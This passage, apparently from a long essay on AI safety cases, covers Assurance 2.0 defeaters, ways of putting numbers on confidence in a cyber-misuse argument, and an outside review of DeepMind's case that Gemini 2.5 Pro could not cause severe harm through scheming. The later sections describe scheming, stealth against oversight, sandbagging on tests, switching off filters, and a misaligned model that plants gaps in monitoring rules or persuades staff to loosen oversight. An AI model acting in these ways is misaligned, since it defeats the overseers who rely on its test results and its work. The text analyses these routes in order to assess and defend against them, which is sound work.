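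| C. The analysts may have missed a mistake in the gateway | Minor | Two teams checked the program separately | Chief engineer |

Bloomfield and Rushby require people to accept residual doubts consciously and on the record. In a real file the last column would hold names, so that an auditor could question the person responsible. For example, the reason given for doubt B is weak, because the agent may be a better attacker than most strangers. The auditor can dispute that reason with the head of security without reopening the rest of the case.

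The reviewers finish with a "sentencing statement", in which they conclude that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. They also explain why others should trust their judgement. The suggested headings include their understanding of the system, the doubts they actively explored and the evidence that could have disproved the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that reviewers cannot sign off a case after merely sampling it, which is stricter than the practice of ONR's inspectors.

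### Whether an AI system can meet the bar

Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works. They had in mind aircraft and reactors, in which engineers designed each part for a purpose. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, so an indefeasible argument about how a capable model will behave is probably not possible yet. In the example, the company met the standard only by no longer relying on what the agent was able or willing to do.

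A model that is a long way from being dangerous may be an exception. If an agent cannot complete the first of twenty stages of an attack, even after training and with an expert's help, few new facts would change the decision, although this margin shrinks with each more capable model.

Requiring deduction also achieves less than it seems to. The company could have made step 3 deductive by adding a side-claim that the testers got the agent's best performance, but all the uncertainty would then have moved into that side-claim. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name "natural language deductivism" for this style of reasoning as a criticism, because informal arguments do not really work like proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the name "with pride". The deductive form is still useful to an auditor because it puts the uncertainty in one sentence that someone can challenge.

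A harder problem is that, under Assurance 2.0's own definition, a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Read literally, this definition rules out every case, since nobody can list what they have overlooked. Reviewers can only judge whether the search for doubts was thorough, so in practice the standard is lower than the definition suggests.

### Who decides which doubts are credible

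If developers and reviewers disagree about a defeater, each side can record its own supporting argument. Someone then has to choose between the arguments, and the method does not specify who. A company that wants to release its agent could declare it "not credible" that the agent failed on purpose, and the case would look complete, though the record would at least show that a person made that choice. A reviewer who does not answer to the people selling the agent would be better placed to decide.

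Counting defeaters does not avoid the problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a rival approach in which reviewers write confidence as a pair of numbers, so a case that has resolved 9 of its 10 defeaters scores 9|10. But the score does not show how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The 2020 manifesto also tied confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters considered. By 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby were warning that authors could inflate the count with trivial variations. They now prefer to judge the search for defeaters as engineers judge hazard analysis, by the method's track record and the care taken.

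In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini a project report and asked each to list defeaters. The lists overlapped heavily on the main risks. From the overlap, he estimated that the 40 or so defeaters listed came from a total of about 70, the way biologists estimate a fish population by tagging, though he called the figure "not meaningful". It is probably too low, because models with similar training data tend to find and miss the same doubts. Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield judged to be the key one, although they found the general class it belonged to. He also noted that "anything might be a defeater", so a long list can hide the few that matter. Newer models may well search better, but someone will still have to pick out the important defeaters.

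### What Bloomfield and Rushby would trust an AI to do

Bloomfield and Rushby object that current AI testing lacks theories. Developers can measure how a model performs in a test, but nobody has an accepted account of what the result implies about the model in use. They are also sceptical of making a dangerous model safe by further training, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". As with reactor software, adding a second, independently developed AI probably makes a system safer but does less to increase confidence in it.

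Bloomfield and Rushby put more trust in arguments from design. For example, a civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This argument is stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. The gateway argument is also an argument from design, since it holds however capable or ill-intentioned the agent is, provided the agent cannot get round the gateway. There are few such arguments for a general-purpose model that anyone can use for anything, and developers cannot list the hazards of uses they do not know about. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through a set of representative applications instead.

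They are more open to using AI to help write and challenge safety cases. In another experiment, Bloomfield had Gemini translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical notation. It handled most of them well, but 36 lost or changed their meaning. For example, a claim about "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became one about "complexities". He found the models useful for a second opinion on defeaters, but warned that relying on them "can displace actual thinking effort". If a signatory lets a model both raise the doubts and answer them, the record could be complete even though no person has understood the case.

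## A cyber misuse case: putting a number on confidence

Someone who has read every defeater in a safety case may still want to know how confident to be in its top-level claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and five colleagues tried to express that confidence as a probability. They applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. They found it very hard to produce trustworthy numbers, but thought trying could still improve a safety case.

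### The argument

Barrett's team started from a template that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. The template's top-level claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and two claims support it. The first is that the model, even without its safeguards, would give no useful help to attackers who use known methods. Developers can test this inability argument with hacking exercises. The second is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so this claim relies on noticing such an attack and switching the model off in time.

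The team worked out part of this half with invented details. The company would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, and no attack would do more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. To meet the deadline, the company must detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within the next five days, and shut the model down within one more day. The team added a side-claim that these steps follow each other without delay.

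The team attached a defeater to the detection step because attackers have used new methods for many weeks before anyone noticed. It attached another to the shutdown step because managers under pressure to keep the model running may ignore the procedure. Another weakness is that the evidence for the damage claim covers only losses in the seven days after people detected past attacks, and leaves out whatever the attackers did earlier.

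### How doubt adds up

To calculate confidence in the top-level claim, an assessor uses the evidence to give each claim at the bottom of the argument a probability, then combines the probabilities step by step. Suppose a claim depends on five subclaims all being true, and each is 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%.

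The assessor can also add up the doubts. The chance that at least one of the five subclaims is false is at most 5 × 5% = 25%, so the claim is at least 75% likely to be true. Barrett's team says this bound assumes independence, but it holds however the subclaims are related. The figure could be as high as 95% if the subclaims are always either all true or all false. Shared causes therefore help here, unlike with the reactor's two pumps, because a single false subclaim is enough to defeat the claim.

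Both results fall quickly as the argument grows:

| Necessary subclaims | Product, each at 95% | Bound, each at 95% | Product, each at 99% | Bound, each at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 8% | 0% | 61% | 50% |

For the seven-day claim, the team assumed probabilities of 60% for detection, 90% for the update and 80% for the shutdown, given the evidence for each. It gave the four side-claims probabilities between 70% and 90%. Multiplying all seven figures gives 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, which exceeds 100%, so the lower bound on the probability that all seven hold is zero.

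The team made up these inputs to illustrate the method, so the 17% isn't evidence about any real model. Running the calculation backwards is more informative. To be 95% confident in this one fragment, an assessor would need 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. In a full case with 70 parts, each would need about 99.93%. Nobody can judge whether executives would switch off a profitable product with that much precision.

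As with the elements of a crime, splitting a claim into more parts also tends to lower the calculated result, even if it makes the argument more thorough. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise a result by hand to allow for this, so the final figure depends on how much they raise it.

### Fifty forecasters from one model

Many of these probabilities can come only from expert judgement. The Delphi method is a standard way to collect it. Experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Barrett's team had no human experts available, so it used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The team told each copy to play one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight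 to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

The team first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance actually happen. But good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gives every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happen, can be perfectly calibrated. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans.

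The team then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the Goemans template was to be correct:

| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers have datasets that undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
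| Evaluators under pressure may bias the choice of tasks | 66% |
| Developers cannot see all later enhancements to the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets round fine-tuning | 19% |

If the defeaters were independent, the chance that all eight are wrong would be about 1 in 3,700. Even if they are not independent, the chance cannot be more than 27%, because the most likely defeater has only a 27% chance of being wrong. The team expected developers to remove most of these doubts with further work, so the figures apply to an unfinished template.

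The team ran the procedure ten times and got similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. It counted this as a strength because an outsider could reproduce the estimates. But the 50 copies had the same training, so their agreement is no more reassuring than agreement between the four channels at Sizewell B, which ran the same software. Seven of the eight estimates also lie within 11 points of each other, which may mean that the panel could hardly distinguish between these defeaters. The procedure also gives more weight to steady answers, whether or not they are right.

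### Which doubt to tackle first

Developers have to settle every defeater eventually, but the order affects how soon they find out that the system needs redesigning. Barrett's team would begin with defeaters that threaten the logic of a step, followed by those that would force the largest changes. It ranks the rest by a score:

score = (probability that the defeater is correct + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort needed to settle it.

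In the example, the doubt about detection has a score of (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The 0.08 is how much overall confidence would rise, from 17% to 25%, if refuting the doubt raised the figure for detection from 60% to 85%. The doubt about the shutdown has a lower score, (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developers should investigate detection first.

The probability outweighs the gain in this formula. A defeater that is 90% likely to be correct but has no effect on the top-level claim would score 1.5 if it took the same effort as the doubt about detection, and would rank above it. The team allows different weights for the three inputs and recommends testing how much they matter. It would be simpler to start with the defeaters that would change the release decision if correct.

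Monitoring may miss a new kind of attack, and this doubt could not sensibly be given a number. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk of accepting the doubt, but nobody can estimate the harm from an attack they cannot describe. The team concluded that probabilities are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for measuring absolute confidence. It thought a more realistic goal was for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer had tried to reduce them.

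### A formula for each kind of argument

Bloomfield and Rushby published a new method in December 2025. Their earlier formulas, the product and the sum of doubts, treat every subclaim as a necessary part of the claim above it. But an author may include a subclaim as a second reason to believe the same thing, and this should raise confidence. Under the new method, the assessor decides how the subclaims are related and picks the formula to match. Their example has three subclaims, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

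| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and the relation is unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| They cover separate shares of the concerns (50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 86.5% |
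| They overlap completely | The highest of the three | 90% |
| They are independent reasons for the same claim | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 99.7% |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidence levels for the later subclaims if the earlier ones are true. The choice of formula affects the result more than small differences in the inputs do.

If the claim needs all three subclaims, it cannot be more likely than the least certain of them, 80%. The higher results assume that confidence instead means the share of all concerns about the claim that a subclaim has removed. This makes sense for two methods of checking the same program, since each may catch mistakes that the other misses. The weighted average fits a claim such as "the system will cope with the next fault", when only one kind of fault happens at a time. An assessor who uses it for "the system copes with every kind of fault" will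 be overconfident.

The assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no dangerous leftover code, and an analysis of the program text gives 90%. The doubts multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the methods are independent, the result drops to about 90%, which is lower than for testing alone. This is too low, because testing still gives 95% confidence even if the analysis adds nothing. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

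The method assumes that reviewers have already judged the argument sound and settled its defeaters, and that the assessor knows how far the reasons overlap. Two reasons that each give 49% confidence give 74% together if they are independent, but the combined figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98% depending on the overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby advise trying different assumptions about the overlap and investigating further if the results differ significantly.

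For complicated relations, they recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which, with a table of probabilities for each fact. In their example, a faulty program passed its tests 33% of the time, partly because the standard used to mark the tests could also be wrong. When they required a specification that was easier to test against, the figure fell to 13%. They admit the inputs were "plucked from the air", but the network still showed where better evidence would help most.

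They also reworked the seven-day claim from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* and concluded that multiplication was right after all, because each step matters only if the previous one succeeded. Their answer was 21.8%, but it leaves out the 80% side-claim about delays. Including that brings the figure back to 17%, so the new method doesn't increase confidence in this argument.

### Earlier techniques and their counterexamples

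Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), had already cast doubt on this kind of calculation in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reviewed 12 techniques. Where they could, they changed some of the inputs in the inventors' own example and checked whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the techniques. The other three had no suitable example.

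In one example, engineers had eliminated two hazards, and an assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. The technique gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway found that raising the 85% to 99.9% increased the result to 90.0%, and lowering it to 0.1% reduced the result only to 86.4%. By this calculation, an assessor almost certain that the list had gaps, as the Nimrod's did, should still have been fairly confident that the system was safe.

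With another technique, good evidence about some hazards could mask bad evidence about another. In an argument covering 21 hazards, discrediting the evidence on one reduced the measure of support only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, the measure fell to 0.08, although neither the system nor what was known about it had changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method multiplies by confidence in the list of hazards, so a hopeless list brings the result close to zero. They add that reviewers would have rejected such an argument before calculating anything. This answers the first counterexample, but the averaging formula still has the other problem, which is that one weak subclaim can lower the result only slightly. If 19 subclaims have 95% confidence, one has 20%, and all have equal weight, the average is 91%. The method then relies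 on a reviewer having already spotted the weak subclaim.

Graydon and Holloway were more troubled by the lack of trials. The best evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation. They wanted researchers to test whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether equally good arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. They add that consistency is not enough, because a technique that always gives "medium confidence" would be perfectly consistent. The same objection applies to the panel of 50 copies.

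Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with derivations and worked examples rather than trials of this kind. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

### Estimating the harm itself

Another approach is to estimate the harm, as nuclear engineers do, instead of confidence in an argument. A developer could then replace "no unacceptable risk" in the top-level claim with a figure. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have tried this for cyberattacks.

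In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a criminal group that breaks into a large American company with targeted emails, installs malware and steals data or money. They studied only the malware step. Forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The researchers showed experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success at the malware step if its AI model could reliably solve that task but none harder.

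With the models of late 2024, the estimate rose to 30–35%. With a model that could solve all of Cybench, it was 40–65%. Much of this spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For a task that took humans 42 minutes, final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% in one group and from 27% to 28% in the other. The more worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them greatly. The other group thought that the exercises were too tidy to show much about writing real malware. A trial comparing people working with and without the model would be more useful than more exercises of the same kind, which would not settle the disagreement.

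Only seven experts in the study answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks got harder. Discussion may also have produced some of the agreement within each group. For the easiest task, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after hearing the others.

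Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went on to model nine complete kinds of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general approach. The expected damage per year is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 groups each try four times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage each time they do. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by a fifth, the total roughly doubles, because 1.2<sup>4</sup> is about 2.07. Errors multiply in the same way. If each factor could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, the total could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $640 million. The researchers therefore asked for ranges and ran a Monte Carlo simulation,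 which repeatedly draws a value for each factor and multiplies them to show how widely the total could vary.

Nine human experts made estimates for one of the attacks, and the researchers used language models playing experts for the rest. In seven of the nine attack models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage, and all four factors contributed to the increase. Neither novices nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from the AI systems.

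The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and disagreed more as the AI model's assumed ability rose. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans but often lower quantities. They also estimated a lower total risk, with more certainty, especially for highly capable AI models. A developer who replaced human experts with simulated ones would therefore tend to get a more reassuring answer, with less warning that it might be wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

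Even a good estimate of harm needs a separate judgement of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for combining the two, where *P* is the probability that the safety argument is correct:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose a developer claims a 0.1% risk of catastrophe with 95% confidence, and the risk would be 5% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is 0.095% + 0.25%, or about 0.35%, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Halving the claimed risk would reduce the total only to about 0.30%, while raising confidence to 99% would reduce it to about 0.15%.

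### Whether numbers help

When people describe their confidence in words, they may not notice that they disagree. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted "a fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the failure. But relying on numbers can also lead people to dismiss valid concerns. Engineers had serious concerns about the space shuttle Challenger's seals in cold weather, while managers relied on far too optimistic risk calculations. Bloomfield and Rushby cite both examples and conclude that numbers can improve judgement if they are well founded and used carefully.

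The Cybench workshop shows the benefit of using numbers. Both groups could have agreed that AI "gives attackers some help", but their estimates showed that they would have meant different things by it. In discussion, they traced the difference to a specific question about the exercises. Anyone who saw only the average of all seven estimates for the 42-minute task, which was 36%, would have missed the disagreement.

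Numerical estimates also let people check an assessor's calibration, but only once the outcomes are known, and it would be unacceptable to wait for a series of AI catastrophes to do so. Developers could instead score assessors on questions that are settled sooner, such as whether outside testers will get round a safeguard within a month, or whether investigators will sustain a particular defeater. A good record would be some reason to trust the assessor's other estimates, although rare disasters may be harder to judge.

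A calculated confidence should not be the pass mark for a release, because an assessor under pressure could choose whichever formula gives a high enough answer, and the result would look as precise as one reached honestly. If a developer does use numbers, the file should include the assessors' separate estimates, as with GRADE ratings, and the results under the formulas the developer rejected.

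## Google DeepMind's scheming case and its outside review

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, they argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time, could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers assessed the argument using Assurance 2.0 and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers described the strength of the evidence in words rather than numbers and concluded that the case had important gaps.

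### Two abilities, at least one of them missing

DeepMind did not try to show that the model's aims were good, which is very hard to prove. It argued from the model's abilities instead, in two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about its own setting and use them.
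- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both branches are true, the conclusion follows. To support the first branch, DeepMind cited experts on the need for situational awareness. For the need for stealth, it compared the model to an employee, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind used tests to support the second branch.

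Because a model would need both abilities, the case can still hold if one set of tests is misleading. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If these are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But if the model recognised all the tests and failed them on purpose, both results would be wrong for the same reason, and the chance could be as high as 10%. Good tests also can't make the case sound if its first branch, that a model needs both abilities to do severe harm, is wrong. If there is a 20% chance that a model could do such harm without having both, the argument has at least a 20% chance of being unsound.

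### The tests and their results

Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the tests, which included five stealth challenges and 11 on situational awareness. In one stealth challenge, the model handled customer support tickets and had to resolve as many as possible while following company rules. It could resolve more by cheating, but only if an overseer did not catch it. The testers compared its scores with those of people who did the same task. The awareness challenges mostly required the model to change its own surroundings, for example by switching off a swear-word filter so that it could write an angry email.

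The model had 50 attempts, with software that prompted it to reason step by step and reflect. It succeeded about 44% of the time at one stealth challenge, Decision Sabotage, and about 35% at another, Oversight Pattern, which was similar to human performance. It rarely succeeded at the other three. It failed every attempt at eight of the 11 awareness challenges, and its best result was 42%, on a task where it had to give itself access to a disabled tool. Google counted two of the five stealth challenges and two of the 11 awareness challenges as solved. It concluded that the model was below its critical level for instrumental reasoning, the point at which, without extra safeguards, Google could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

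These totals depend on the pass mark. The model succeeded at least once on three awareness challenges, but Google counted only two as solved. In the same report, Google counts a hacking challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeds. Phuong and colleagues called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Fifty failures also don't rule out some ability, since a model that could do a task 5% of the time would still fail 50 times in a row about 8% of the time. If thousands of employees use the model, it will have far more than 50 chances to succeed.

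### The doubts DeepMind listed

The reviewers' list contains 20 defeaters, and they credit DeepMind with having noted ten of them already:

| Part of the argument | Doubts that DeepMind had noted |
|---|---|
| A model would need the stealth of a top human | It may have a superhuman skill, such as writing code that nobody can follow. It may act too fast for people to stop it. It may have more opportunities to do harm than an employee has |
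| Oversight of models will be as strong as oversight of staff | People may have to check too much AI-written code. Costs may tempt the company to weaken oversight |
| Stealth tests | They may be too hard or too specific to show whether the model could sabotage code or research. The human scores were few and noisy |
| Awareness tests | They may be too hard or too specific |
| Both sets of tests (listed once for each) | The model may have failed on purpose, or better software around it might bring out more ability |

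DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future, covering the model's immediate successors for about four months. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind considered the ten doubts acceptable, but it had not estimated the risk they posed or explained why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, these doubts are open defeaters and the case is unfinished. DeepMind's openness still helped the reviewers, who could start from its list of doubts.

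### Scope and criticality

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months on the review. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence each other. They then divided up the detailed work.

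The reviewers started with the scope of the top-level claim, which was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Most of the argument concerned only harm through scheming, and the paper's abstract described the model more cautiously as "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims were. If so, the case needed much more evidence about oversight.

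DeepMind had not defined severe harm either, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion of damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

DeepMind also had not said whether the claim covered only the language model or also the software, memory and tools around it. The reviewers described the deployed system themselves, listing 11 components, including the people who give the model tasks and check its work. DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model, but the others may supply some of the ability it lacks. For example, a model does not have to work out its situation if its instructions describe the company's network. Memory from earlier tasks could have the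 same effect.

The reviewers rated criticality as high, partly because the claim was about severe harm. They considered exposure substantial even if only DeepMind's own staff used the model. They also doubted that people could control the harm once it began, since scheming is covert by definition. In a car or an aircraft, this combination would call for the most rigorous evidence. The rating involved some guesswork about how Google used the model, but it was reasonable to assume a wide setting because DeepMind had not defined one.

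### Other routes to severe harm

The reviewers then brainstormed ways an internally used model could cause severe harm and worked out four groups of them in detail. They wanted to know whether a model could cause harm in any of these ways without the two abilities in DeepMind's first branch.

In one group of routes, a misaligned model weakens the company's defences while doing routine work, and a more capable successor exploits the weakness. For example, the first model might write a monitoring rule that skips certain files. The change is small, and the person checking it trusts AI-written code. Months later, the successor uses the gap. The reviewers thought the model would probably need situational awareness for this but not much stealth, because people cannot check everything an AI writes. They rated the plausibility of these routes as low to moderate, but rising.

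In another group, staff gradually stop understanding the work they have handed over to AI, so they cannot tell when something has gone wrong. This could happen even with a perfectly aligned model. In a third group, a misaligned model attacks directly, and the surrounding software combines harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence.

The last group starts with an employee's mistake. An engineer gives a coding agent access to live systems, and the agent changes a setting along with some code. The automatic checks pass and a colleague approves the change, but under normal traffic it causes a long outage for hospitals and airlines. The agent doesn't need stealth or situational awareness to cause this.

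These scenarios are credible, but the plausibility ratings are the reviewers' opinions. Some of them also do not address DeepMind's main argument. For example, an outage caused by a well-meaning agent is not scheming, so it counts against the broad top-level claim but not against the narrower claim that most of the paper defends.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The first branch of DeepMind's case depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They looked for counterexamples and described two as especially clear.

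On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. At both companies, a single bad change got past the normal checks without exceptional stealth.

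Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike meets their definition. Both incidents were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, in which someone has to find a weak point and exploit it without arousing suspicion. That reply is only partly convincing, because checks that miss an honest mistake may also miss sabotage disguised as one. The review briefly mentions a better example, a trader at the French bank Société Générale who deliberately evaded oversight, hiding unauthorised bets that cost about €4.9 billion in 2008. It is impossible to say whether he had "top human-level" stealth, because DeepMind did not define the term precisely.

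The evidence on situational awareness was also weaker than the label "expert consensus" implied. DeepMind cited two works for the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. One of them, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that don't require it, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it.

### Checking the logic

Two reviewers each took one branch of the case, looked for defeaters at every step and then criticised each other's work. They found undefined terms, missing side-claims and evidence given with no explanation of why it supported the claims. Some of these faults break the rules of a particular format, but the last is serious in any format. An auditor can't check the reasoning if nobody has explained why a model's failure to edit a configuration file shows that it lacks situational awareness.

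The reviewers also objected to the "at least one is missing" structure. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could do harm if its instructions contained the information it needed, and a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, which would be much harder. If DeepMind were 90% confident that each ability is missing, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 99% confident that at least one is missing but only 81% confident that both are. DeepMind's logic is valid, so the disagreement is over whether severe harm requires both abilities.

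### Weighing the evidence in words

Two members of the team rated how strongly the test results supported each of DeepMind's claims, choosing from strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. Like Assurance 2.0's confirmation measures, these ratings describe how much the evidence favours a claim, not how probable the claim is.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
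|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters in real use | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

There was moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the abilities it would need to scheme in deployment.

When judging stealth, the reviewers gave the most weight to two challenges. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden content past a monitoring program. A very stealthy model should have done better at both. The reviewers gave less weight to a long strategic task because a model could fail it through poor planning. The model did about as well as people in Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern, which was weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In Decision Sabotage, current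 models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time.

Nine of the 11 awareness tests depended on the model realising that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. All 11 were set on a Linux computer. Most lasted one session, so they could not show what a model might learn about its situation over weeks of use.

The reviewers said they did not publish probabilities because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. To see how much the overlap matters, suppose that a model without situational awareness always fails the nine similar tests, while a model that has it fails each one 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, nine in a row favour the absence of situational awareness by a likelihood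 ratio of about 50,000. If a model that fails one test always fails the rest for the same reason, such as clumsiness with configuration files, the ratio is only about 3, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

The verbal scale avoids false precision, but the reviewers did not say how strong evidence must be to count as "moderate" instead of "weak". They also published one joint rating for each claim, so readers cannot see whether the two assessors initially agreed. Trained GRADE raters often disagree even with published criteria, and this review had none. A rough range for each likelihood ratio, such as "between 2 and 10", would have shown readers what the words meant.

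The two assessors did not find these outputs directly useful, which is a little surprising because the review's central finding is one of them. The reasons behind the ratings are probably more useful than the ratings. A developer that learns nine of its 11 tests are nearly the same can write different ones, but it can't do much with a rating of "weak confirmation".

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers finished by writing three counter-cases, in which they tried to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that the model would cause severe harm.

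The reviewers first object to how DeepMind used its test results. DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model with even modest situational awareness could sandbag the tests for situational awareness, so treating its failures as genuine assumes what DeepMind was trying to prove. The reviewers also repeat Bloomfield and Rushby's point that testing from the outside cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as one in a billion. This second objection goes too far, because DeepMind claimed no such rate and requiring one would mean rejecting every AI safety case based on tests.

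The second concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not say who checks the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can switch it off. AI models work faster than employees and produce more than people can read. Many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. If AI also writes the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken the oversight meant to contain it.

The third says that tests of the finished product are not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. Companies update their models constantly, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. Google, for example, ran the stealth and awareness tests on a preview version from 25 March 2025, but its report's conclusion covers versions up to 17 June. Google allows for such changes by setting alert thresholds well below its critical levels and retesting regularly. This works if abilities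 grow gradually, but some may not. Situational awareness and planning also make a model more useful, so Google is trying to improve the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on.

The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out to save space, so readers can't check the reviewers' reasoning as closely as the reviewers checked DeepMind's.

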